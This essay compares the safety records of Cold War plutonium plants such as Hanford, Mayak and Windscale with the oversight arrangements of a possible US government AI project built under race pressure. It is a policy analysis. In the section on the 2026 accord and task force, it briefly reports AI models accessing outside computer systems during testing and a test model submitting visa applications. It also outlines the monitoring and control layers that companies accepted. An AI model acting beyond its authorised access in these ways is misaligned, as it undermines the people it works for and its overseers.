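# What Cold War nuclear production accidents imply for safety in a government-run AI project under race pressure

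## The Cold War production plants and the prospect of a state AI project

Between 1944 and 1989 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain made plutonium and other materials for nuclear weapons in secret plants. The plants largely regulated themselves, and the work harmed employees and people who lived nearby. Their record is useful to anyone designing or judging the safety arrangements of a government project to build advanced AI while its leaders fear a rival will build it first.

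### The plants and the people in charge of them

Making plutonium for a bomb took several industrial steps. Operators ran fuel through a nuclear reactor, let the spent fuel cool, separated the plutonium from it chemically and then shaped the metal. They also had to store the waste. Accidents could happen at any step, so "production accident" here means any accident or harmful release at a plant that makes, separates, shapes or stores nuclear weapon materials, or stores their waste. One type is a criticality accident, an unintended nuclear chain reaction that gives off a burst of radiation but is not a bomb explosion.

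Accounts of these accidents use two kinds of units. Curies and becquerels measure how radioactive a quantity of material is. One becquerel is one decay per second, and one curie is 37 billion becquerels. Sieverts measure the dose a person receives, weighted for biological harm. The number of curies released is not enough to determine how badly people were hurt, because that depends on how much of the material reached them.

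The main American sites were Hanford, Savannah River and Rocky Flats. The Atomic Energy Commission, and later the Department of Energy, was responsible for them and ran them through contractors. The Soviet atomic ministry ran Mayak, and the UK Atomic Energy Authority ran Windscale. Each of these agencies was largely a self-regulating producer, an organisation that sets, applies and checks the safety rules for its own production. The alternative is an overseer, a body outside the producer's chain of command that checks safety and reports to someone else. An overseer may or may not also have stop authority, the recognised power to halt work against the wishes of those responsible for output.

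Secrecy made outside checking harder. Classification legally restricts information to people who have a clearance and a need to know it. Compartmentalisation also divides the work so that each person knows only what their own task requires.

### What counts as a state AI project

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time. A state AI project, as used here, is a government-run or government-directed project to build the most capable AI systems, regardless of who employs the staff. A project counts as the state's if officials decide what it produces and how fast. The American weapons plants were state projects in this sense, even though contractors worked at them.

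Governments can get involved in AI well short of that point, and a project could grow out of any of the lesser arrangements.

| Form | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary coordination | Obtains promises from companies, which check themselves | White House accord of September 2026 |
| Access and testing | Examines models before release, with the developers' agreement | Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 |
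| Public research programme | Leads and funds work that uses AI for chosen ends | Genesis Mission |
| Direction through contractors | Sets the goals and supervises, while companies do the work | The American weapons plants |
| Full ownership | Owns the developer outright | Proposals to nationalise AI companies |

The first three rows show which officials would probably be involved in a state AI project and what habits of oversight they would bring to it, though none of the three meets the definition of one.

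In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Critics of the comparison include Gibbons (2026), who argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer takes the opposite side in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or even state ownership, in the name of safety, security or jobs, and that AI is only the latest case. Ackerman worries about private owners, but the plutonium plants that harmed their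 neighbours belonged to governments, so public ownership alone does not ensure safety. That record doesn't prove Thierer right either, because a government might direct AI development for military reasons regardless of the safety arguments, and the project would then need rules.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the American programme that looks most like a state project on paper. It belongs to the Department of Energy, which inherited the weapons plants, and Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, leads it. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as an effort to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025) states its ambition to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform."

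*Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) describes the mission as a $5 billion programme and reports that the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories will lead 13 of its projects, in fields such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the first-year cohort had reached 297 projects by October 2026.

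These projects apply AI to science. Doubling scientific productivity does not require the department to train the world's most capable general model, and the programme is spread over 297 projects rather than concentrated in a single crash effort. Still, Genesis provides the government with staff, laboratories and a budget line for AI, which a later administration could build on if it wanted a frontier project.

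### Testing before release

The government is also involved through its security agencies. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a classified process for assessing how capable AI models are at cyber operations. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), officials build a secret benchmark, and a model that passes the secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary.

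Mingyan Liu, who wrote the analysis, objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outsider with the technical skill to catch a mistake takes part, and there are no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would examine. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

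That is a sensible fix when companies build the models and the government checks them, but it would be much weaker in a state AI project. The research centres are independent of AI companies but not of the state, because they work under contract to the Department of Defense. If the government were the developer, they would be assessing their own funder's product.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

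The government's dealings with the companies became more formal in the autumn of 2026, after several of them disclosed that their models had accessed outside computer systems during testing. On September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The accord's name reflects an executive order of the same day that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

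Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and guard against unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
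4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of the above and sees that the company acts on them.

This arrangement includes an outside auditor, which is more than the phrase "self-regulation" might suggest, but the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. Because its findings go to the producer, the auditor is not an overseer by the definition given earlier. As Mascellino describes them, none of the four layers includes the power to halt training or release.

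The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also praised working with the companies rather than regulating them. The signatories did not all read the accord the same way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", and Basu notes that the text leaves room for later laws or regulations.

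Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), it coordinates the federal effort so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. The vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Office of Personnel Management and the Pentagon.

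Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, quotes the group's charter, which requires it to plan for threats that AI makes possible while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". The same body must therefore keep the country ahead and prepare for the dangers. It builds no models, so combining these tasks may do little harm for now. If the government began to direct frontier development through the same officials, they would be close to running a producer that regulates itself.

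Clayton also told the *Wall Street Journal*, "The risk of not being first is high." Amodei had argued in September for a coordinated slowdown to allow more time to evaluate new models properly. Clayton rejected the idea: "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy." Race pressure here means using the belief that a rival may get there first as a reason to save time at the expense of safety. Clayton's remarks come close to this, and fall short only if the evaluations can be done properly at the present speed, which Amodei doubts. The other danger in the plutonium plants, routine neglect, can arise without a rival. It is the gradual loss of care in a plant that has run for years without a disaster and is under no special deadline.

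The Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the charter started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". They discussed no new laws or rules.

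They did take up incident reporting. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official among the vice chairs, is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). The group's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The group's leaders warned companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", though Stan reports no new rule to back this up.

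In the United States, companies still train and release the frontier models. The government asks for early access to some of them, collects reports when something goes wrong, and pays for a great deal of AI-assisted science. It does not yet decide what the companies build or when they must stop.

<!-- Note to the editor, not for print: this section is incomplete. No source page covered the Cold War half, and the research note said not to fill it from memory. Missing: the hazards at each production step, the dated table of sites and events, Aschenbrenner's forecast, and China's role in frontier development. The short account of the plants, the units and the 2024 Commission proposal rests mainly on the brief and still needs sources. -->

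## Comparing the Soviet, American and British safety records

If the American government started deciding what AI companies build, it would be in the same position as the Soviet, American and British governments that ran the plutonium plants. Soviet plutonium workers received average radiation doses roughly 7 to 20 times those of nuclear workers in Britain and the United States. But the Western plants were not especially careful in their early years, and the reasons for the difference in doses matter to anyone who expects democratic institutions to keep a secret project safe.

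### What to measure

Counting accidents, such as criticality accidents, is one way to compare the programmes, but the count depends on what each government admitted to and leaves out deliberate releases. Total curies released is another measure, but it combines materials that behave very differently. Iodine-131 loses half its activity every eight days and collects in the thyroid, while strontium-90 stays radioactive for decades and collects in bone.

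Dose is a closer measure of harm. Researchers often give it in grays, which measure the energy the body absorbs from radiation. For gamma rays, one gray is about one sievert, and a milligray (mGy) is a thousandth of a gray. People ultimately care about illness and death, but a small study can miss real harm, so finding no effect near one plant does not prove that it was safer than a plant where researchers found one. The fairest single measure is probably the average dose per worker among people hired in the same years.

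### Radioactive releases

Hanford's largest release to the air came from ordinary production. According to the US National Academies committee that reviewed the evidence, operators urgently needed to recover plutonium, so they processed spent fuel after only a few days of cooling, when it still held a lot of iodine-131. They released 685,000 curies of it between 1944 and 1947. *More About the Hanford I-131 Releases*, a summary by the federal health agency ATSDR, gives a total of 740,000 curies, mostly from 1944 to 1951.

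*Reconstruction of radionuclide releases from the Hanford Site, 1944-1972* notes that the technology for limiting iodine releases did not exist before 1950. But operators could have reduced the releases by letting the fuel cool longer before processing it, though this would have delayed getting the plutonium. They later extended cooling to about six months, which is more than 20 half-lives of iodine-131 and leaves less than a millionth of it.

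At Mayak, operators poured liquid waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream used for drinking water. *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023) puts the total at about 100 petabecquerels between 1949 and 1956 (a petabecquerel is a million billion becquerels). About 95% of it went into the river between March 1950 and November 1951, according to *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*. In September 1957 an explosion in Mayak's waste store released another 74 petabecquerels into the air. Less than two weeks later a reactor at Windscale caught fire and released 1.8 petabecquerels of iodine-131, according to *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024).

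| Release | Years | Petabecquerels | Curies | How it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, iodine-131 | mostly 1944–51 | 27 | 740,000 | Routine processing of fuel |
| Mayak, Techa River, mixed waste | 1949–56 | 100 | 2.7 million | Dumping |
| Mayak, waste store, mixed waste | 1957 | 74 | 2 million | Explosion |
| Windscale, iodine-131 | 1957 | 1.8 | 49,000 | Reactor fire |

Accidents caused less than 40% of the radioactivity released. The rest came from decisions about how to run the plants. Those decisions led Hanford to release about 15 times as much iodine as the Windscale fire did. In December 1949, Hanford's staff also released radioactive material in an experiment called the Green Run.

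These four entries are not national totals. Hanford also discharged radioactive material into the Columbia River, and Windscale piped its effluent into the Irish Sea. Mayak put waste into Lake Karachai, and when the lake dried in 1967, wind spread contaminated sediment across the surrounding area (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025, *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals*).

### Doses to workers

The best information on Soviet workers comes from the Mayak Worker Cohort, which Russian researchers began assembling in the 1980s from the plant's personnel files. *Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers* (Sokolnikov, Preston et al., 2015) covers 25,757 members who started work between 1948 and 1982. The main Western counterpart is INWORKS, the International Nuclear Workers' Study, which pools 309,932 workers from France, Britain and the United States. Its American members worked at Hanford,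 Savannah River and three other sites. *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* (Daniels, Bertke et al., 2024) gives average doses for INWORKS workers. Both studies calculate the external dose to the colon, which is close to the dose most internal organs receive, so the figures are reasonably comparable.

| Group | Workers | Average career dose (mGy) |
|---|---|---|
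| Mayak, all | 25,757 | 354 |
| INWORKS, British | 147,872 | 20.2 |
| INWORKS, American | 101,363 | 16.8 |
| Mayak, hired 1948–58 | 13,434 | 583 |
| INWORKS, hired before 1958 | 71,293 | 30.3 |
| Mayak, hired 1959–82 | 12,323 | 104 |
| INWORKS, hired 1958 or later | 238,639 | 13.9 |

Mayak's figures for workers hired in 1948–58 and 1959–82 are averages across shorter hiring periods, weighted by the number of workers in each. The Mayak dose was about 19 times the INWORKS dose among early recruits (583 divided by 30.3) and about 7.5 times among later recruits. The second ratio may overstate the gap, because the Mayak group includes nobody hired after 1982, while INWORKS probably includes many people who were, when doses were lower.

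INWORKS also mixes plutonium workers with people from power stations and the British defence ministry, who generally had less exposure. *Mortality and cancer incidence following occupational radiation exposure*, an analysis of Britain's national register of radiation workers, groups workers by first employer. The average dose was 53.6 millisieverts at British Nuclear Fuels, which later ran Windscale, 34.0 at the UK Atomic Energy Authority and 8.0 at the Ministry of Defence. Mayak's average was about 7 to 10 times as high as the first two. The true ratio is probably somewhat higher, because the British figures are badge readings, which tend to exceed the dose to an internal organ. Most of the disagreement about how much worse Mayak was could therefore result from comparing it with different groups of Western workers.

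Azizova, Grigoryeva and Hamada (2026), in *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system*, found that the average Mayak worker received 0.25 grays in 1951 alone, about 12 times what the average British worker in INWORKS received over a whole career. The annual average fell to 0.05 grays over the next decade and eventually levelled off at 0.008. Even at that rate, a Mayak worker would have reached the American career average in about two years.

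All of these are external doses. Workers who inhaled plutonium also received an internal dose, and *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* reports that this exposure was much higher among Mayak workers than among American or British workers in similar jobs. It also describes Mayak's external doses as substantially larger than those at Hanford, the most similar American plant.

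### Illness among workers and neighbours

Comparing nuclear workers with the general public can make a plant look safer than it was, because people fit enough to hold a job tend to be healthier. *Cancer mortality and morbidity among workers at the Sellafield plant* (Douglas, Omar and Smith, 1994) found that among 14,282 workers at Sellafield, the site that includes Windscale, the cancer death rate was 4% below the national rate, but that doesn't mean the plant did them no harm. It is better to compare workers who had high doses with colleagues who had low ones, and to estimate how much each gray of radiation raises the death rate.

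Sokolnikov and colleagues analysed 1,825 deaths among Mayak workers from solid cancers (tumours, not blood cancers) outside the lung, liver and bone. After allowing for plutonium, they estimated that a gray of external dose raised the death rate from these cancers by 12% (95% confidence interval 3% to 21%). The INWORKS estimate for solid cancers other than lung cancer is 46% per gray (90% interval 18% to 76%).

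Multiplying each estimate by the average dose gives a rough burden per worker:

- Mayak: 0.354 grays × 12% per gray ≈ a 4% higher death rate from these cancers
- INWORKS: 0.0177 grays × 46% per gray ≈ a 0.8% higher rate

On this measure the Mayak workforce did about five times as badly, but its average dose was 20 times as high. It isn't clear why each gray appears to have done less damage at Mayak. Errors in the early dose records could be part of the reason, since Daniels and colleagues also found a weaker effect per gray among Western workers hired before 1958.

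The calculation also leaves out cancer of the lung, where inhaled plutonium first lodges. *Lung cancer risk from plutonium* pooled 789 lung cancer deaths at Mayak with 406 at Sellafield. For a 60-year-old man, each gray of plutonium dose to the lung added between five and eight times the normal risk. Since Mayak's workers inhaled far more plutonium, a fivefold estimate of the gap in total harm is probably too low.

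There is less evidence about neighbours. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* describes studies that found more leukaemia in the Techa villages than in comparison groups. Later analyses attributed about 20 of 50 leukaemia deaths to radiation. An earlier study also found that total cancer mortality between 1950 and 1982 was higher among the villagers than among unexposed people in the same region.

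Researchers near Hanford estimated thyroid doses for 3,440 people, most of them young children at the time of the releases. *Hypothyroidism after radiation exposure* reports that those with higher doses were not significantly more likely to have an underactive thyroid. In Cumbria, McNally and colleagues followed 56,086 people born between 1950 and 1958 and compared thyroid cancer rates by the level of contamination where they were born. The two most contaminated areas had five cases, a rate about a third lower than in the rest of the county. With so few cases, the confidence interval runs from 76% lower to 56% higher. The worst-hit area had only 643 births and no cases, so the study could easily have missed a modest increase.

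Doses are more revealing here than diagnoses. The highest thyroid dose measured in a Cumbrian child after the Windscale fire was 160 mGy, although some children who were not measured may have received up to 360 mGy. The average in the Hanford study was 174 mGy, so routine production there exposed a large group of neighbours about as heavily as the fire exposed the child with the highest measured dose.

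### How reliable the figures are

The estimate of Hanford's iodine release rose from 400,000 curies to 685,000 after researchers found plant records in storage, according to the National Academies' *Objectives and Goals of HEDR* (HEDR was the project that reconstructed the doses). The reviewers now consider the figure reasonably complete, but a 70% correction more than 40 years after the event is a reason for some caution about the other estimates.

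The Mayak cohort data also have gaps. Researchers have lost track of about 23% of the cohort's members, mostly because privacy rules stopped them from tracing people who had left the closed city of Ozersk. They had to estimate at least one year's badge reading for 70% of the workers, and only 27% of the workers ever gave samples to test for plutonium. PNNL (2021), the American laboratory that worked on the data, found that a newer method gave higher plutonium doses to the lung and therefore a lower risk per gray, though the workers' actual exposure had not changed. Better estimates may be slow to arrive, because the US Department of Energy ended its support for the joint Russian studies after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Rühm and colleagues reported in December 2025 that many results were still unpublished.

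Doses to the public are even less certain. Shishkina and colleagues reconstructed them for 48,036 people from the Techa villages and the area under the 1957 plume, based on where they lived, what they ate and measurements of strontium in their bodies. The average dose to bone marrow was 0.21 grays, but an individual estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

Errors of this size could greatly change the ratio of worker doses, but they seem unlikely to close a gap of 19 to 1. They matter much more for people living near the plants, and nobody can confidently rank the three countries by illness in that group.

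A comparison per tonne of plutonium would correct for the plants' different outputs, but health studies do not track production, so they lack the output figures it needs. The result would also depend heavily on the years chosen. Hanford released most of its iodine in its first few years, so its early plutonium would look far dirtier per tonne than its later plutonium.

### Brown's comparison of Hanford and Mayak

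The historian Kate Brown's *Plutopia* (2013) makes the best-known case that the American and Soviet plants operated in similar ways. It studies Richland, the town that served Hanford, alongside Ozersk, which served Mayak. Both governments gave plutonium workers good schools, full shops and a middle-class life but did not adequately protect their health, and many residents defended the arrangement. According to the History News Network's summary of Brown's argument, most releases at both plants were intentional and part of normal operations.

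The release figures support Brown on that point. The Techa dumping and Hanford's iodine were both ordinary practice, and both happened in secret.

Brown's comparison with Chernobyl is harder to defend. The introduction to the Carnegie Council's 2017 interview with Brown, *Plutopia*, states that Hanford and Mayak each released almost four times as much radiation as Chernobyl. This is far off for iodine-131. McNally and colleagues put Hanford's release at 27 petabecquerels, about 1.5% of Chernobyl's 1,800. Mayak's two big releases, counting all their radioactive material, come to about a tenth of Chernobyl's iodine alone. A total near four times Chernobyl's would have to include something else, perhaps waste that the plants put into lakes or the ground, much of which would have reached people less readily than iodine in milk.

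Hamblin (2014), in *Plutonium Towns in the Cold War*, is sympathetic to Brown's comparison of the two plants, calling it "a leap worth taking", but objects to the book's account of the 1957 explosion. Brown describes the explosion in one place as a megaton nuclear blast, which Hamblin reckons would be about fifty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and in another as a blast the size of Hiroshima. Russian officials say the explosion was chemical. Hamblin notes that the book's argument doesn't depend on the answer, since a chemical explosion would have spread the same poisons. Hamblin also finds it unclear whether Brown blames governments for deceiving residents or residents for choosing to look away.

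Brown's argument holds despite these objections, but only as a claim about conduct. It does not show that the two plants did equal damage, and the worker doses are strong evidence that the damage was unequal.

### Why the Soviet record was worse

A free press and independent courts can't explain much about Hanford's early safety record, because the public learned of the iodine releases only in 1986, long after the operators had lengthened cooling times. Doses at Mayak also fell by four fifths in the decade after 1951, although the Soviet Union had neither institution.

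Openness may have made more difference to what happened after a release. When Windscale burned, officials promptly banned milk from the surrounding farms, and farmers poured away about three million litres. The heavy dumping into the Techa began in March 1950, but the authorities did not forbid the use of river water in Metlino, 7 kilometres downstream, until August 1951. The other villages got wells in 1953 and 1954, and the authorities never evacuated Muslyumovo, 78 kilometres from the plant.

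Hanford's neighbours also lived in a democracy, but they could not avoid contaminated milk without knowing about the iodine. People in Cumbria benefited from living in a democracy because they knew about the fire. A free press and courts can do little for people who live beside a hazard that is still secret, which is a reason not to assume that a democratic government's AI project would be safe by default.

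The Soviet Union was much poorer than the United States, which presumably limited the equipment Mayak could get. But according to the Wilson Center, Stalin assured Igor Kurchatov, the bomb project's chief physicist, that the country was "not so poor that a few can't live well". A government that could give its bomb-makers houses and cars could probably have spent more on protecting them. Despite its greater wealth, the American government made a similar choice at Hanford. In Brown's account, it and its contractors put more into Richland's amenities than into residents' health.

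*Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* attributes the high Soviet doses to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials. This is plausible, but Hanford started four years earlier, when there was even less experience, and its workers received much smaller doses. American secrecy may have kept Hanford's lessons from Soviet managers. The later start could also have done harm by creating pressure to catch up. But the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and nearly all of the Techa waste went into the river after that, so if managers were rushing, it was to build an arsenal as well as a first bomb.

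The Mayak cohort consists of regular employees, so the use of prisoners and conscripts does not explain the measured gap and suggests that the real gap was wider. Hamblin describes how soldiers and prisoners cleaned up after the 1957 explosion, which allowed the plant to claim a strong safety record for its own workers. Western governments also defined the nuclear industry in ways that suited them. The United States, for example, did not count its Navajo uranium mines as part of the nuclear fuel cycle.

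The remaining explanation is the priority given to the bomb, which fits the timing well. Workers at Mayak and people living near Hanford both had their heaviest exposures in the early years, and the National Academies committee attributes those at Hanford to urgency. But both governments wanted plutonium quickly, so urgency alone can't explain a nineteenfold difference. Soviet managers may have been willing to accept much higher doses for the same purpose. Because each record has only one main plutonium plant and so many causes were present at once, the effect of that willingness can't be separated from the effects of inexperience or bad equipment.

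The gap in worker doses shrank from about 19 times among early recruits to 7.5 times or less among later ones, even though Soviet censorship and the lack of independent courts persisted. More than half of the original ratio therefore probably came from temporary conditions, such as haste and inexperience. The political system may well account for much of the remaining gap.

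## Telling race pressure from routine neglect as causes of accidents

Haste and inexperience both decline as a plant becomes established, so the fall in radiation doses can't show which of them did more harm. The cause matters because the remedies differ. If race pressure causes accidents, a later deadline or an agreement with the rival should prevent some of them. Neither would fix routine neglect, such as failing to notice for months that an alarm had stopped working.

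The two explanations predict different patterns.

| Evidence | If race pressure is the cause | If routine neglect is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Accidents cluster around deadlines and surges in demand | Accidents follow long quiet periods, whatever the demand |
| Type of fault | Someone knowingly skips a step or picks a faster, riskier design | Equipment stays broken, records drift, people forget why a rule exists |
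| Warnings | Managers understand the warning and overrule it to save time | Nobody follows the warning up, or staff no longer see it as one |
| With more time | Staff would have acted differently | Staff would have done the same |

The last row best separates race pressure from routine neglect, because a broken rule can look the same under either cause. But that row depends on what people were thinking, which accident reports rarely record. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) acknowledges that drawing lessons from its cases was "necessarily subjective" for this reason.

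### When the 22 criticality accidents happened

A review by American and Russian specialists has the best data for testing whether the timing of accidents points to race pressure or routine neglect. It covers 22 criticality accidents at plants that processed uranium or plutonium: 13 in Russia, seven in the United States and one each in Britain and Japan. Nine people died. A few of the plants, including the Japanese one, made civilian fuel.

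All but one of the accidents involved liquids, and the shape of the container mattered as much as what was in it. A chain reaction continues only if enough neutrons from each split atom hit other atoms before they escape. In a narrow tank most of them escape through the walls, but in a wide tank the same liquid can start a chain reaction. Engineers call the safe shapes "favourable geometry". At the Japanese plant in 1999, workers poured 45 litres of uranium solution into a wide tank instead of the narrow columns that the licence required, where it would have been harmless. The resulting chain reaction killed two of them.

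| Years | Russia | United States | Britain and Japan | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1952 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1953–56 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1957–62 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 1963–68 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 1969–99 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.2 |

The rush to build a first bomb does not seem to have been the main cause of the accidents, since all 22 happened after the first American test in 1945 and the first Soviet test in 1949. The earliest was in 1953, and 16 fell between 1957 and 1968, when both countries already had hydrogen bombs.

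This is decent evidence against a simple story about the first sprint, but it is weaker than it looks. The early plants had much less material to have an accident with, which is how McLaughlin and colleagues explain the quiet first decade. A fair comparison would count accidents per tonne of material handled, and their review has no production figures. The growth was certainly large. One of Savannah River's two main separation plants processed three tonnes of uranium a day in its first year, 1954–55, and could process 14 tonnes a day from 1959. With nearly five times the work, a plant could have nearly five times the accidents even if its staff were exactly as careful as before. (Savannah River had none of the 22, so growth did not make them unavoidable.)

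Laboratory accidents support the same point. McLaughlin and colleagues separately list 38 accidents in experiments and research reactors, where scientists deliberately brought material close to a chain reaction. Four of those happened at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946, so criticality accidents did occur around the time of the first sprint, among people doing this kind of work.

Some early plant accidents may also be missing from the count. In March 1953 two operators at Mayak saw plutonium solution foam up after they moved it between tanks. They poured it back, diluted it and told nobody. *A Brief History of Nuclear Criticality Accidents in Russia* (Vargo, 1999) reports that the chief operator showed signs of radiation sickness two days later. The building had no criticality alarm, so a milder accident there could easily have gone unrecorded.

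Race pressure is hard to tell from routine neglect mainly because it didn't end with the first bomb. McLaughlin and colleagues note that most of the accidents came in the peak years of the Cold War, when governments thought high production was vital. The dates are therefore evidence against blaming the rush to build the first bomb, but they don't rule out the longer race to build arsenals as a cause.

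### What went wrong in the plants

McLaughlin and colleagues found that every accident had several causes, that human error was always the dominant one, and that equipment failure was never more than a minor factor. They also assign some responsibility in every case to supervisors, senior managers and regulators. Vargo, who described the Russian accidents, ranks the design of the vessels first among the causes and lists personnel errors and broken procedures as major contributing factors.

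These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because managers had chosen the vessels. Before the 1953 accident, nearly all Soviet process vessels had unsafe shapes, "in order to maximize production". This is the review's best evidence for race pressure, since a wide tank holds more and gets the work done faster. But it isn't conclusive, because a manager who chose a wide tank without understanding the danger was inexperienced, not knowingly trading safety for output. The first compilations of data on safe quantities began to appear only in the late 1950s.

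The 1953 accident shows signs of both pressure and carelessness. Mayak had added a second row of tanks in a corridor because the first row couldn't hold all the plutonium solution. The rules allowed 500 grams of plutonium in each tank and required staff to keep three tanks in the first row empty, but two of those three were in use. The operators' instructions would have put 624 grams into a single tank, which was logged as empty but already held another 224 grams. Output had outgrown the plant, which suggests pressure, but the false log suggests carelessness, since meeting a deadline didn't require one.

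Two accidents in 1978, eight weeks apart, show the difference more clearly. One happened that October at the Idaho Chemical Processing Plant, where a leaking water valve had been diluting a chemical solution for about a month. The chart recorder that would have revealed the problem had run out of paper weeks earlier. An alarm shown on the plant's drawings did not exist, and workers were using an old version of the procedure that left out a required test. Uranium built up in a column to about ten times the normal amount. Nobody saved any time by leaving the recorder without paper, so this looks like almost pure neglect.

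In December 1978 an operator at the Siberian Chemical Combine, near Tomsk, broke the rules by asking a colleague to help him move plutonium ingots quickly. The colleague had no written instructions and put an ingot in the wrong container. The first operator then added two more without looking inside. He saw a flash, and surgeons later amputated both his arms up to the elbow. The accident happened nearly thirty years after the first Soviet bomb, and McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the request for help to "production pressures".

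That was pressure to meet a production schedule, and it's unclear whether anyone on the shift was thinking about the Americans. The Japanese accident is a reason not to assume so. Its workers dissolved uranium in steel buckets, which saved about an hour, and the review lists company pressure for efficiency among the likely causes. A civilian firm with no enemy to beat took the kind of shortcut one would expect in an arms race, so shortcuts like these can be evidence that people were in a hurry, but not of the reason.

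### Why the accidents became rarer

The rate of criticality accidents fell about tenfold after the mid-1960s. If neglect were the whole explanation for the accidents, the rate should have risen as the plants aged. McLaughlin and colleagues credit the fall to lessons from earlier accidents, specialists who worked only on this hazard, and written standards. Soviet managers had replaced more than 95% of the unsafe vessels by 1968. *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), from the American Nuclear Society's NCSD Education Committee, gives a similar explanation and also credits better hazard assessment and oversight. It dates the last American accident to 1978 and the last reported anywhere to 1999.

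Some of the American improvement may reflect less work, because demand for new weapons material fell from 1964 and reactors began to close. Still, it is encouraging that Soviet managers replaced the vessels during the arms race, even though this reduced production. A state under race pressure can therefore fix a known hazard if its senior officials decide to.

Better equipment can also hide neglect for a long time. At Novosibirsk, staff did not measure the uranium in their waste solution because nearly all the equipment was designed in a shape meant to prevent a chain reaction. In 1996 they found a uranium deposit that had been building up in one vessel for more than ten years, but they didn't search the tanks further along. Those tanks had slowly bulged, by about 17% on average where uranium had settled, and in May 1997 a chain reaction started in them. Nobody was seriously exposed. The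 Cold War had been over for years, and the review mentions no deadline.

### The Techa dumping and the 1957 explosion

Mayak's two large releases had different causes. Separating plutonium leaves a large volume of radioactive liquid, and from 1949 managers dumped it in the Techa River to keep production going. They could have stored the waste or processed less fuel, but either would have delayed the plutonium. Race pressure explains the dumping well, even though most of it came after the first Soviet test. Inexperience may have made the choice easier, if managers expected the river to dilute the waste more than it did.

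The explosion of September 1957 looks more like neglect, because leaving a waste tank uncooled gained nobody time or plutonium. Radioactive waste generates heat, so Mayak's storage tanks needed constant cooling. According to the account Soviet officials eventually published, one tank's cooling failed and the monitoring equipment did not alert the staff. The liquid dried out, and the salts left behind became hot enough to explode.

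Haste may have contributed years earlier, when Mayak built the store. If the builders hurried and left cooling pipes and instruments that were hard to repair, a failure would have been more likely to go uncorrected. An accident can therefore have both causes, with race pressure producing a flawed design and neglect years later letting it fail. An investigator who looked only at the final week would blame the staff on duty and miss the flaws in the design.

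### The Savannah River reactors

The American record is similarly mixed. In 1985 a supervisor at Du Pont, the contractor that ran Savannah River, wrote a memorandum listing the 30 most significant reactor incidents there since 1957. Two congressional committees released it on September 30, 1988. The Department of Energy said it had not known about the incidents (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Discloses Accident History at Nuclear Plant*), but admitted within days that Du Pont had reported them (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988).

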